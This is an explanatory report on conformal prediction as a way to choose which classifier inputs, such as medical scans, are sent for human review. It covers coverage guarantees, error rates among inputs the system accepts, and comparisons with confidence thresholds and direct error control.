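# Using prediction sets to decide which classifier inputs need human review

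## What is a prediction set, and how can it flag an input for review?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a scan or a document, to one of a fixed list of classes. A prediction set is the list of classes that the classifier cannot rule out for one input. It may hold one class, several or none. Conformal prediction is a family of methods for building these sets for any classifier so that they contain the true class at a rate the user picks in advance, called the coverage, such as nine times in ten. A system can use the size of the set to decide which inputs need review. If the set holds exactly one class, the system acts on that class. Otherwise, a person reviews the input.

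The idea of letting a classifier decline to answer dates back to at least the 1950s. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, looked for the lowest error rate that a character reader could reach at a given rejection rate. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived a general relation between the two rates. Chow's rule rejects an input when the probability of its most likely class falls below a threshold. Conformal prediction dates back to Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik (1998), who in *Learning by Transduction* attached a level of confidence to each two-class prediction and tested this on handwritten 2s and 7s. Their method was less accurate than the standard classifier they had started from, making five errors on 100 test digits instead of one.

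### From a probability to a cut-off

Most classifiers name one class and give it a score. In a neural network, the score usually comes from a softmax function, which turns raw outputs into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. People read these numbers as probabilities, but they are not guaranteed to be accurate for new inputs. A network that has partly memorised its training images could give its first choice a score of 0.95 on every image in a new batch and be correct on only 80% of them. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) treats softmax outputs as a heuristic because they may be informative but may also be "arbitrarily overfit".

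A set built directly from the softmax probabilities may not contain the true class as often as intended. Suppose we add classes, starting with the most probable, until their total reaches 0.90. If the probabilities were exactly right, the set would contain the true class at least 90% of the time, but with a real classifier the figure might be 75% or 97%. Measuring it requires labelled examples that the classifier has never seen.

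Split conformal prediction uses such examples and leaves the trained classifier as it is. The user first chooses α, the tolerated miss rate, say 0.10. The rest takes four steps:

1. Hold out n labelled examples that play no part in training. These form the calibration set.
2. Run the classifier on each of them and compute a nonconformity score, which says how badly a class fits an input. The simplest one is 1 − p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the true class. A confident right answer scores near 0 and a confident wrong answer scores near 1.
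3. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ as the cut-off q. The half-brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
4. For a new input, score every class in the same way and keep each class that scores at most q. This amounts to keeping every class with a probability of at least 1 − q.

During calibration, only the true class of each example gets a score, because its label is known. A new input has no label, so every class is scored as a candidate. An older version, full conformal prediction, uses all the labelled data for both training and calibration instead of holding some out, but it must refit the model for every candidate class of every new input. This is rarely practical with a large network. Angelopoulos and Bates describe the split version, which uses held-out data for calibration, as the most widely used.

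### Why the true class usually stays on the list

The guarantee depends on the odd-looking position in step 3. Suppose we knew the new input's true class and computed its score. There would then be n + 1 scores, n from the calibration set and one new. If nothing distinguishes the new example from the others, its score is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest, ignoring ties. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives the same intuition using a bag. If all n + 1 examples are put in the bag and their order is forgotten, the new one is equally likely to be any of them.

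The chance that the new score is no larger than the k-th smallest calibration score is therefore k/(n+1). With k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, that chance is at least 1 − α. The true class is in the prediction set exactly when its score is at most q, so coverage is also at least 1 − α. Ties between scores can only raise coverage. Without ties, coverage is at most 1 − α + 1/(n+1), which limits how over-cautious the sets can be.

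The formula uses n + 1 because using n can leave coverage just short of the target. Suppose there are 100 calibration examples and α is 0.10. Using n would set the cut-off at the 90th smallest score, for a coverage of 90/101, or 89.1%. Using n + 1 moves it to the 91st, which raises coverage to 90.1%. The correction matters more when there are few calibration examples. With eight, the formula gives position nine, and there is no ninth score. The cut-off is then infinite, so every class stays in every set and every input goes to a person for review. At this α, a finite cut-off requires at least nine examples.

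The argument assumes that calibration examples and new inputs are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint probability. It does not depend on the quality of the classifier or the shape of the data's distribution. Independent draws from one fixed population are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite archive, even though they are not independent. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives a toy example with two variables that are each 0 or 1. The pairs (0, 1) and (1, 0) each have probability 3/8, and (0, 0) and (1, 1) each have probability 1/8. Knowing one value helps to guess the other because they tend to differ, but the variables are exchangeable because swapping them does not change these probabilities.

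If a researcher shuffles a hospital's scans from last year and assigns some to calibration and the rest to testing, the shuffling makes the two groups exchangeable. Next year's scans from a new machine may not be exchangeable with the calibration scans, and then the ranking argument fails because its first step assumes exchangeability.

The figure of 1 − α is also an average, in two ways. It averages over easy and hard inputs, so coverage among singletons, the sets with exactly one class, can differ from it. It also averages over the calibration sets that could have been drawn. Once the calibration set is fixed, the system's long-run coverage is some number near the target. Angelopoulos and Bates show that, across calibration sets, this number follows a Beta distribution with parameters n + 1 − l and l, where n is the number of calibration examples and l is (n+1)α rounded down. For 99 calibration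 examples and α = 0.10, the standard deviation is about three percentage points, so a system with a nominal 90% coverage could easily cover 87% or 93% of inputs for as long as it used that cut-off. With 1,000 examples, coverage typically falls between 88% and 92%, and Angelopoulos and Bates suggest roughly that many examples for most purposes.

### A worked example

With 99 calibration examples and α = 0.10, the position is 100 × 0.90 = 90, so q is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.80, every class with a probability of at least 0.20 stays in the set. If a second, stronger classifier had a cut-off of 0.40 on the same examples, a class would need a probability of at least 0.60 to stay. The table applies both cut-offs to three inputs with possible classes A, B and C.

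| Probabilities of A, B, C | Scores (1 − p) | Set at q = 0.80 | Set at q = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.93, 0.05, 0.02 | 0.07, 0.95, 0.98 | A | A |
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 0.45, 0.65, 0.90 | A, B | empty |
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.50, 0.70, 0.80 | A, B, C | empty |

At q = 0.80, the probabilities (0.93, 0.05, 0.02) give a prediction set containing only class A, so the system can act on that class. The probabilities (0.55, 0.35, 0.10) give a set of two classes, so the system flags the input for human review, whereas an ordinary classifier would predict A in both cases.

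A prediction set can be empty. A cut-off of 0.40 means that at least 90 of the 99 calibration examples had a probability of 0.60 or more on their true class. An input with probabilities (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) gets an empty set because even its top probability is below 0.60. An empty set always misses the true class, so it counts toward the 10% of misses that the user agreed to tolerate. It does not mean that the input belongs to none of the three classes.

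The cut-off q determines which kind of flag can occur. At q = 0.40, a class needs a probability of at least 0.60 to be included in the set. Two classes cannot both reach that, so every set holds one class or none. At q = 0.80, the threshold falls to 0.20. The most likely of three classes always has a probability of at least one third, so no set is empty. With only two classes, all flags come from empty sets when q is below 0.50 and from sets with both classes when q is above 0.50.

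### What the choice of score changes

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that a system could achieve coverage trivially by listing every class every time. Prediction sets are useful because they are short for easy inputs and longer for hard ones, and this depends on the score.

A bad classifier does not break the coverage guarantee, but it mostly creates extra work for reviewers. Suppose the scores are pure noise, drawn independently for each of two classes. With α = 0.10 and a large calibration set, each class is included in the set with a probability of about 0.90. About 81% of sets then contain both classes, 18% contain one and 1% are empty. The true class is in the set 90% of the time, as the theorem requires, but a person has to review the 82% of inputs whose sets contain both classes or neither. The other 18% get a single class, which is correct only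 about half the time.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) describes 1 − p as the canonical score for classification. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, it yields the smallest sets on average, but it tends to cover hard groups of inputs too rarely and easy ones more often than necessary. To address this, adaptive prediction sets (APS) sort the classes from most to least likely and score each class by adding its probability to those of all the classes ranked above it. With probabilities (0.55, 0.35, 0.10), class B scores 0.55 + 0.35 = 0.90, whereas 1 − p would give it 0.65. Regularized adaptive prediction sets (RAPS) add a penalty to the score of each class beyond a chosen rank, which keeps long tails of unlikely classes out of the set.

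Average set size is a slightly odd target when the purpose is to decide whether a person should review an input. A set with two classes and a set with nine each lead to one review, though the larger set may take longer. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) starts from the observation that a singleton, a set with only one class, is often the most desirable outcome, and that anything larger may require human intervention. Its method trades average set size against the frequency of singletons while keeping the coverage guarantee, and in its experiments it balanced the two better than existing methods.

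### From the set to an action

Under the basic rule, if the prediction set contains exactly one class, the system acts on that class. If it contains several classes or none, the system sends the input to a person for review.

*Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) works this out formally for two classes. The method accepts sets that contain one class and rejects the rest. A set with both classes is an ambiguity rejection, because the classifier cannot tell the classes apart. An empty set is a novelty rejection, because the input resembles neither class well enough. The distinction would be useful to a reviewer who wants to know whether an input is ambiguous or unusual, but whether an empty set signals novelty depends on whether the score measures novelty. With the score 1 − p and a cut-off below 0.50, an input that the classifier splits evenly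 between the two classes gets an empty set, even though it is about as ambiguous as an input can be.

Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues also describe the sets through p-values. The p-value of a class is the share of all scores, including its own, that are at least as large as its own. A class stays in the set as long as its p-value is above α. Suppose an input's two classes have p-values of 0.30 and 0.04. At α = 0.02, the set holds both classes, so the input goes to a person. At α = 0.10, it holds one class, so the system acts. At α = 0.35, it is empty, so the input goes to a person. Raising α to tolerate more misses therefore reduces the amount of review only up to a point, after which empty sets start to replace sets with one class.

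Not every system sends empty sets to a person. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) sorts cases into "violation" and "no violation" using a separate cut-off for each class, and treats a singleton as "Proceed" and a set of two as "Review". When neither class passes, the procedure adds the likelier one, so no set is ever empty. APS, as Angelopoulos and Bates present it, has a similar fix. Adding a class can only raise coverage, so the guarantee still holds. But under this convention the probabilities (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) at q = 0.40 would give the singleton A, and the system would act without review on a class to which it had assigned a probability of only 0.50. Two systems with the same classifier, α and calibration set can thus send different inputs to review if only one of them fills empty sets.

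The basic rule also treats all single-class sets alike, which makes little sense when one class is much more serious than the other. In medical screening, a system that sorts scans into "healthy" and "diseased" can instead release a scan when the set contains only "healthy", flag it when the set contains only "diseased", and defer to a clinician when the set contains both classes or neither.

| Prediction set | Basic rule | Medical variant |
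|---|---|---|
| healthy | act | release without review |
| diseased | act | flag as a suspected finding |
| healthy, diseased | call a person | defer to a clinician |
| empty | call a person | defer to a clinician |

In the medical variant, a person reviews three of the four outcomes. If a healthy patient's set reads "diseased", a clinician spends some time on the case and can correct the mistake. But a diseased patient whose set reads "healthy" goes home, and nobody looks at the scan again.

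## What does the coverage guarantee promise about inputs nobody reviews?

A hospital that releases some scans without review needs to know the accepted error rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the inputs the system handles alone. The coverage guarantee does not give this rate, because coverage is measured over all inputs, including those sent to a person. A system with 95% coverage can therefore be wrong on much more than 5% of the inputs it handles alone.

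With 10,000 inputs, two possible classes, α = 0.05 and no empty sets, about 500 prediction sets miss the true class. A set with both classes cannot miss, so all of these misses are singletons. If 40% of the sets are singletons, the system answers 4,000 inputs without review and gets about 500 of them wrong, or 12.5%. If 90% are singletons, coverage is still 95%, but the system gets about 500 of 9,000 wrong, or 5.6%.

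### The error rate among singletons

Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues derive the general result for two classes by splitting the misses according to the size of the set. An empty set always misses, a set with both classes never does, and a singleton misses at the accepted error rate. If the overall miss rate is α, then

α = P(empty) × 1 + P(singleton) × (accepted error rate) + P(both) × 0,

and therefore

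accepted error rate = (α − P(empty)) / P(singleton).

The result cannot be negative, because every empty set is a miss, so P(empty) is at most α. The proof covers a version of conformal prediction that breaks ties at random and is given the true label after each prediction. With a fixed calibration set, the average miss rate is at most α, so the right-hand side becomes an upper limit, which is fairly tight if there are no ties.

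In the first equation, α is a weighted average of two miss rates, one for singletons and one for flagged inputs. The accepted error rate exceeds α whenever the fraction of flagged inputs with empty sets is below α. In the earlier example of a classifier that outputs noise, α was 0.10, 18% of sets were singletons and 1% were empty. The formula gives an accepted error rate of (0.10 − 0.01)/0.18, or 50%, as expected from guessing between two classes.

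In *Confidence Classifiers with Guaranteed Accuracy or Precision*, Johansson, Sönströd and colleagues (2023) warned against reading α as the error rate of singleton sets. They said that rate is "almost guaranteed to be (significantly) higher" than α. They explained that the guarantee applies before anyone has seen the set, and that the chance that the set omits the true label changes once its size is known.

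They tested conformal classifiers on ten public two-class datasets, splitting each at random 100 times, and reported the overall miss rate and the average number of classes per set. With two classes and the score 1 − p, a given cut-off can produce empty sets or sets with both classes, but not both kinds, so these two averages are enough to calculate the accepted error rate. The table shows this rate for two of the datasets, based on their results for a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees.

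| Dataset | α | Singletons | Flagged inputs | Accepted error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.01 | 9.1% | 90.9%, both classes | about 12% |
| German credit | 0.05 | 27.2% | 72.8%, both classes | about 19% |
| German credit | 0.10 | 43.8% | 56.2%, both classes | about 23% |
| Chess endgames | 0.05 | 95.5% | 4.5%, empty | about 0.5% |
| Chess endgames | 0.10 | 90.1% | 9.9%, empty | about 0.2% |

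On the credit data, the forest is right only 66% of the time when it classifies every input. Even with α at 0.01 and nine in ten inputs going to a person, about 12% of the automatic answers are wrong. On the chess data, the forest is right 98.5% of the time, so it makes far fewer mistakes than α allows. The procedure reaches its 10% miss rate by returning empty sets for the inputs the forest is least confident about, most of which it would have classified correctly. The warning from Johansson and colleagues therefore holds when empty sets are rare, as they are on hard problems, but not for their own chess results.

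The formula also combines "healthy" and "diseased" singletons into one error rate. A hospital that releases "healthy" singletons without review and has a clinician check "diseased" ones needs the error rate for "healthy" singletons alone, which could be higher or lower than the combined rate.

### More than two classes

With three or more classes, a set can hold several classes and still miss. If a set lists two classes out of five, the true class may be one of the other three. Such a set goes to a person, so its miss does not add to the accepted error rate, but it does use up part of α. Wrong singletons can therefore make up at most α of all inputs, which gives

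accepted error rate ≤ α / P(singleton).

Suppose a system sorts 10,000 scans into five classes with α = 0.05 and produces 4,000 singletons. The coverage guarantee allows an average of 500 misses. If all 500 were singletons, 12.5% of the automatic answers would be wrong, which is the upper bound. If 200 of the misses are instead sets of two, three or four classes, at most 300 automatic answers are wrong, or 7.5%. The guarantee doesn't determine how the misses divide between singletons and larger sets, so the true error rate could be anywhere up to the bound. When the share of singletons is below α, the bound is above 100% and doesn't limit the error rate.

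Gazin, Heller and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting informative conformal prediction sets with false coverage rate control*, study the same problem for any number of classes. They consider an analyst who discards only the sets that list every class, since those carry no information. These sets always contain the true class, so discarding them removes no misses and raises the miss rate among the rest. Gazin and colleagues also simulated an analyst who keeps only the sets that leave out one chosen class, much as a hospital might release every scan whose set leaves out "diseased". With ordinary conformal prediction, the miss rate among the kept sets exceeded α in every simulated setting. The researchers propose methods that hold this rate at α directly.

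### Estimating the rate without labels

The two-class formula contains probabilities that nobody knows, but a system can count its own sets. If n inputs yield e empty sets and s singletons, Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues estimate the accepted error rate as

(nα − e) / s.

Of the nα misses expected among n inputs, e are empty sets and the rest must be singletons. With 2,000 inputs, α = 0.05, 20 empty sets and 1,100 singletons, we can estimate the error rate among singletons as (100 − 20)/1,100, or 7.3%, without labeling any of the 2,000 inputs.

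The estimate uses the miss rate from the theorem without measuring the actual rate. If a new scanner pushed the true miss rate up to 12%, the calculation would still use 5%. The estimate is also noisy at large α, where there tend to be many empty sets and few singletons. In a small batch it can be negative. For example, with 100 inputs, α = 0.05 and seven empty sets, it would be (5 − 7)/s.

A hospital can make separate estimates for groups that it can identify from the input. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues give sex and age as examples for predicting Alzheimer's disease. The hospital calibrates within each group and counts the group's inputs, empty sets and singletons. It cannot do the same for patients who have the disease, because it does not know who they are.

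Johansson and colleagues make a related estimate using each input's confidence, which they define as one minus its second-largest p-value. If m of n inputs have a confidence of at least λ, they expect n(1 − λ) errors among those m. For instance, if 600 of 1,000 inputs have a confidence of at least 0.96, the system should make about 40 errors on those 600, an error rate of about 6.7%. This calculation ignores empty sets. That doesn't matter with two classes and the score 1 − p, but the calculation would overstate the errors with a score that allows both empty sets and two-class sets at the same cut-off.

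On the German credit data, these estimates matched the actual accuracy almost perfectly at rejection rates from 10% to 90%. The method needs a whole batch of inputs, so it does not suit a system that must decide on each scan as it arrives. Johansson and colleagues also adapt it to estimate precision, the share of correct answers among the inputs that the classifier assigns to one class. With an estimate for the class "healthy", the hospital could work out what share of its releases are mistakes.

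*Multi-class Classification with Reject Option and Performance Guarantees using Conformal Prediction* (García-Galindo, López-De-Castro and Armañanzas, 2024) presents a method for more than two classes that estimates the accuracy resulting from a given rejection rate. It can also estimate recall, the share of a class's true members that the classifier finds. In tests on six multi-class datasets, García-Galindo and colleagues found the estimates reliable and the method effective compared with ordinary probabilistic classifiers. These estimates are more useful for planning than the bound α / P(singleton), which can be far above the true error rate. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues instead suggest building a separate two-class model for each class, but their formula would then apply to each yes-or-no answer, not to the combined one.

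### Error-reject curves

Repeating the estimate for many values of α gives an error-reject curve, which plots the accepted error rate against the share of inputs the system rejects. The curve turns back once α is large enough for empty sets to start replacing singletons, so two values of α can give the same reject rate with different error rates. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues advise choosing the value with the lower error rate.

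They drew such curves for three public datasets, reshuffling the data many times:

- On *qsar-biodeg*, which has 1,055 examples, they used full conformal prediction and scored each class by the distance between the input and its nearest neighbour in that class. They started with 100 training examples and predicted 200 more. At best, about 40% of the sets were singletons, so the system had to reject at least about 60% of inputs whatever the value of α.
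- On *spambase*, with 4,601 examples, they trained a random forest on 500 examples and calibrated it on another 500. Very low error rates were possible, but perhaps only at a reject rate that few users would accept.
- On a California housing dataset of 20,640 examples, they retrained the model as new labels arrived in batches. This is closer to how an organisation might run such a system, although the batches still came from a shuffled archive.

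The 60% floor on *qsar-biodeg* arises because an input gets a singleton only when α lies between the p-values of its two classes, and no single α lay between them for more than about 40% of inputs. The floor depends on the classifier and the score as well as the data, so a stronger model might well have a lower one.

If reviews are expensive and mistakes are tolerable, a user can choose the largest acceptable reject rate and read the resulting error rate off the curve. If mistakes are the main worry, the user can instead choose an error rate and read off how many inputs people would have to review.

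### What one calibration set can deliver

This report has so far treated α as the true miss rate, but coverage varies with the calibration set, following the Beta distribution introduced earlier. To prove this, Angelopoulos and colleagues replace each calibration score with the share of all possible scores that are no larger than it. If there are no ties, these shares behave like random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. With 1,000 calibration examples and α = 0.10, the cut-off is the 901st smallest score. The system's long-run coverage is therefore the 901st smallest share, which follows a Beta(901, 100) distribution.

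Across calibration sets, coverage has a mean of 90.0% and a standard deviation of about one percentage point. Nearly half of all calibration sets would give coverage below 90%, about one in seven below 89%, and about one in fifty below 88%. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) calls a calibration bad when it leaves coverage well below the target, and points out that the usual guarantee fixes only the mean of this distribution. How often bad calibrations occur depends on the distribution's lower tail.

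The error rate among accepted inputs varies more than coverage does, because the formula divides by the share of singletons. With 40% singletons, no empty sets and α = 0.10, the formula gives 25%. If calibration happens to produce 89% coverage instead of 90%, the rate rises to about 27.5%.

A hospital can protect itself against an unlucky calibration set by using a stricter cut-off. Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to choose one so that coverage falls below the target for no more than a chosen share, δ, of calibration sets. With 1,000 examples, α = 0.10 and δ = 0.10, the cut-off moves from the 901st score to the 913th, which is like running the ordinary method with α at about 0.088. This correction requires independent draws from one population, while the average guarantee requires only exchangeability.

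Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues use a simpler and more cautious correction, which subtracts √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) from α, where n is the number of calibration examples. In the same case, this would lower α from 0.10 to about 0.066. With a probability of at least 90%, the error rate among accepted inputs would stay below (0.10 − P(empty))/P(singleton), with both probabilities taken at the stricter cut-off. The paper also prints the stricter rate in the numerator, but its argument supports only the original α there.

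According to Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues, earlier papers overlooked this step. Linusson, Johansson and colleagues (*Reliable confidence predictions using conformal prediction*, 2016) and Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues (*Conformal predictions for hybrid system state classification*, 2019) applied the singleton formula without correction, using a fixed calibration set. Their error rates are approximately right when the calibration set is large. Johansson and Löfström co-wrote both the 2016 paper and the paper by Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues that corrects it.

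### From the average to one patient

Coverage also averages over patients. Suppose that 80% of patients have clear scans and 20% have unclear ones. If the sets contain the true class for 98% of the clear scans and 58% of the unclear ones, overall coverage is exactly 90%, but patients with unclear scans get far less protection than that.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, contrast this average with a guarantee for a given individual. No useful method can provide an exact individual guarantee without assumptions about how the data are distributed. When inputs are continuous measurements, no two patients are exactly alike, so the calibration set can't show how often the method misses for patients identical to the new one.

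Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a useless way to guarantee coverage for every patient. The system lists every class with probability 1 − α and no class with probability α, so each patient's set contains the true class with probability 1 − α, whatever their scan looks like. But every set is either full or empty, so the system would send every scan to a clinician. If patients fall into a few known groups, using a separate cut-off for each group guarantees coverage within every group. A similar approach can maintain coverage for rare classes.

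The accepted error rate has the same limitation. A rate of 12.5% is an average over all the inputs the system handled alone, and any that were close to the cut-off probably had a different risk of a mistake from those far from it.

### Common misreadings

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* compares the confusion about individuals to a common mistake with confidence intervals. People often read "95%" as the probability that a particular interval is right, when it describes how often the procedure succeeds over repeated samples. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist and co-author of that paper, collects four misconceptions from medical applications in *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*.

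One mistake is to think that conformal prediction measures uncertainty for each patient. Hullman's example is a commentary in *Nature Medicine* that presents it as a tool for "personalized measures of uncertainty". The mistake is easy to make because the system builds each set from the patient's own data. A commenter on her post suggested a more modest reading, in which a flag means that the model cannot classify this case at the chosen confidence level. Hullman accepted that wording, provided that nobody interprets it as the probability of a class for this particular patient.

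The nonconformity score depends on the model, and a model can be confident about an input unlike anything it has seen. With the score 1 − p, such an input may well get a singleton and go through without review. The score therefore can't be relied on to detect that the inputs have changed, although some papers describe it as a measure of how strange a new input is. Some methods keep their coverage under certain changes in the data, but the user must specify in advance which kinds of change to allow for. Some papers that cite these methods omit this requirement.

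The basic split method of conformal prediction guarantees coverage only on average over patients and calibration sets. Sceptics mistakenly dismiss conformal prediction for this reason. Hullman objects that they ignore the variants that provide coverage within each class or group.

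## Would a confidence threshold or direct error control do better?

A system can choose inputs for human review without prediction sets by flagging every input whose highest class probability falls below a threshold, such as 0.90. With two classes and the score 1 − p, where p is the predicted probability of a class, a prediction set flags the same inputs as such a threshold. Conformal prediction chooses the threshold, but the classifier alone determines which inputs rank as doubtful. This is the main objection to using sets for flagging.

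### Two classes

Let p₁ be the higher of the two probabilities. A class stays in the set only if its probability is at least 1 − q.

- If q is below 0.50, the set holds the top class when p₁ is at least 1 − q and is empty otherwise.
- If q is 0.50 or higher, the top class always stays, and the other class drops out when p₁ is above q.

Ties aside, the system therefore flags every input whose top probability is below q or 1 − q, whichever is larger.

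Cut-offs of q = 0.80 and q = 0.20 both give a confidence threshold of 0.80. Suppose 70% of inputs have a top probability above 0.80, and the classifier is wrong on 5% of those. With q = 0.80, flagged inputs get sets containing both classes, so only wrong singletons miss the true class, and the overall miss rate is 3.5%. With q = 0.20, flagged inputs get empty sets, which always miss, so the rate is 33.5%. Two users who chose α = 0.035 and α = 0.335 would therefore get the same flags, the same automatic answers and the same 5% error rate on accepted inputs.

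A natural choice of α can also result in almost no inputs being sent for review. If α is close to the classifier's ordinary error rate, q is close to 0.50 and nearly every set contains exactly one class. For example, a user who asks for 95% coverage from a two-class classifier that is 95% accurate gets hardly any flags.

The user needs a better classifier or a better score to improve which inputs are flagged, rather than how many. *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis* compared three networks that sort small tiles of tissue images into two lung cancer subtypes. All three met their coverage targets. At α = 0.05, the best network gave a single subtype for 41,570 more tiles than one of the others, an increase of 31.4%. The conformal step was the same for both, so the gain came from the networks.

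### Three or more classes

With more than two classes, the two rules can disagree. If no set is empty, a set is a singleton exactly when the second-highest probability is too low for its class to be included. The system then applies its threshold to the second-highest probability and ignores the highest.

Suppose there are ten classes, the classifier's probabilities are right, and q = 0.90, so the prediction set includes every class with a probability of at least 0.10. One input has a probability of 0.28 for its top class and 0.08 for each of the other nine. Its set contains only the top class, so the system acts on that answer, which has a 72% chance of being wrong. Another input has probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 for two classes and zero for the rest. Its set contains both classes, so it goes to a person, although the top answer has an 88% chance of being right. A threshold on the highest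 probability would never accept the first input while rejecting the second.

This example is extreme, and the problem disappears at some cut-offs. When q is below 0.50, no set can hold two classes, and the rule is again a threshold on the top probability. The version of adaptive prediction sets that never leaves a set empty also amounts to a threshold on the top probability, because it stops at one class when that probability alone reaches the cut-off.

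Gazin and colleagues give the general result that the smallest α at which an input's set has at most one class is its second-largest p-value. If all classes share one cut-off and the score is one minus the class's predicted probability, ranking inputs by that p-value is the same as ranking them by their second-highest probability. Other scores produce other rankings. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* reports that its score often reduces the share of non-singletons by about 20% while making the average set only slightly larger. That means less review, but coverage alone doesn't show whether the extra singletons are as reliable as the original ones.

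### Chow's rule

Chow's rule minimizes expected loss by sending an input to review when its top probability, p₁, is below a threshold. Suppose a review has a loss of 1 and a mistake has a loss of 10. Answering an input then has an expected loss of 10 × (1 − p₁), so review is better whenever p₁ is below 0.90.

Many users cannot measure a review and a mistake in the same units. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, study two goals that don't require this. A user can set the highest acceptable error rate and accept as many inputs as possible, or set the share of inputs to accept and minimize the error rate. They prove that both goals lead to the same strategy as Chow's cost model. The system ranks inputs by expected loss and rejects those above a threshold, with a random choice for inputs exactly on it.

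The error threshold for a single input can be higher than the target for the average error rate. A system with a 5% target may accept inputs that have a 15% chance of being misclassified, as long as it also accepts enough safer ones.

When some mistakes are worse than others, each class may need its own threshold. Suppose the loss is 1 for a review, 100 for a missed disease and 5 for a false alarm. To minimise expected loss, the system should release a scan as healthy only when the probability of disease is below 1%, but it can call a scan diseased when the probability of health is below 20%. Applying both rules requires two separate thresholds instead of a single cut-off for both classes, and this can be done with or without prediction sets.

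The proofs assume that the true probabilities are known, or at least that the system can rank inputs correctly by expected loss. Lin, Glass and colleagues (2022), in *SCRIB*, tested what happens when it cannot. They compared a single confidence threshold with a set classifier that has a separate threshold for each class, with both methods aiming to control the overall error rate. They scored each method out of 100 for accuracy across different rejection rates. On synthetic data with exactly correct probabilities, the single threshold scored slightly higher, at 90.1 against 89.9. On archived heart-rhythm recordings, the set classifier scored about 83 against the single threshold's 77, and on one sleep dataset about 91 against 88. The two methods were nearly level on chest X-rays and a second sleep dataset.

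A confidence threshold is the best rule when the probabilities are right, but a more flexible rule can do better when they are biased towards some classes. Another remedy is to rank inputs by a separate score, trained to predict which ones the classifier will get wrong. Such a score consistently outperformed common baselines in experiments by Franc and colleagues. A system could use it with either a plain threshold or a conformal cut-off.

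### What the set still adds

A confidence threshold alone does not guarantee any particular error rate. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) calls choosing a threshold that meets an error limit while answering as many inputs as possible "the central calibration problem". Conformal prediction is one principled approach to this problem, although its coverage guarantee does not directly limit the error rate among accepted inputs.

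The set also gives the reviewer a shortlist. A set of two narrows the search considerably when there are 39 possible eye conditions, but when there are only two classes, a flagged set lists both or neither and so doesn't help. The case for sets over a threshold is therefore much weaker for two-class screening, which is common in medicine.

The quality of a prediction set depends on how the system builds it. Lin and colleagues asked a neurologist to rate the sets for 50 sleep recordings on a scale from 1 to 5. Sets with separate thresholds for each class averaged 3.86, and sets with one shared threshold averaged 3.42. These ratings are one doctor's opinion, and they don't show whether reviewers classify recordings better with a set than without one.

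A system can also accept sets with more than one label. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes a more general rule, in which the user sets a maximum set size and the system defers when a set is larger or empty. A hospital might accept a set of two conditions if both require the same treatment.

Set size is a coarse way to order the review queue. *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* (2026) points out that K classes allow at most K nonempty set sizes. The paper also examines conformal confidence, which is one minus the second-largest p-value and varies continuously. If a reviewer has 200 flagged scans, all with two-class sets, and time for only 50, conformal confidence or the plain probability would be more help than set size in choosing which to review.

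### Limiting errors among accepted inputs

If the purpose of flagging is to make the remaining answers safe, a system could control their error rate directly. *Consistency of plug-in confidence sets for classification in semi-supervised learning* (2015) makes an early version of this argument, saying that the major drawback of conformal prediction is that its risk ignores the reject option. The paper's method instead fixes the probability that the system classifies an input.

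Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, distinguish two kinds of error limit. Marginal deployment risk is the number of mistakes among accepted inputs divided by the number of all inputs, while selective deployment risk divides by the number of accepted inputs only, as the accepted error rate does.

Ordinary prediction sets provide only marginal error control, which Bai and Jin consider natural for a fixed risk budget. They recommend selective control when a system should accept only low-risk cases, as a hospital would want for scans that no one will review. Their method can enforce either kind, including for mistakes that vary in size, such as the error in a predicted length of stay in intensive care.

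### Conformal triage for head CT scans

*Conformal Triage for Medical Imaging AI Deployment* (Angelopoulos, Pomerantz and colleagues, 2024) applies direct error control to head scans. Its method sorts scans into low-risk, high-risk and uncertain groups without building prediction sets, despite the name. It controls the positive predictive value, which is the share of scans called abnormal that are abnormal, and the negative predictive value, which is the share of scans called normal that are normal.

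The classifier gives each slice of a scan a probability of abnormality, and a second, simple model combines these into one score for the whole exam. The method then searches for two thresholds:

1. Start with the strictest threshold for "abnormal", and find the calibration exams that score above it.
2. Count how many of these exams are actually normal, and compute an upper confidence bound on the error rate from the binomial distribution.
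3. Lower the threshold step by step for as long as the bound stays within the allowed error rate.
4. Repeat the search from the other end for "normal", and leave every exam between the two thresholds uncertain.

The confidence bound guards against a calibration set that happens to contain unusually few errors. Suppose the user allows a 5% error rate and wants the bound to hold with 90% probability. Even if the classifier makes no errors on the calibration exams above the threshold, it takes at least 45 such exams to bring the bound below 5%. If abnormal scans are rare, the threshold for classifying a scan as abnormal has to be cautious because there are few examples to learn from.

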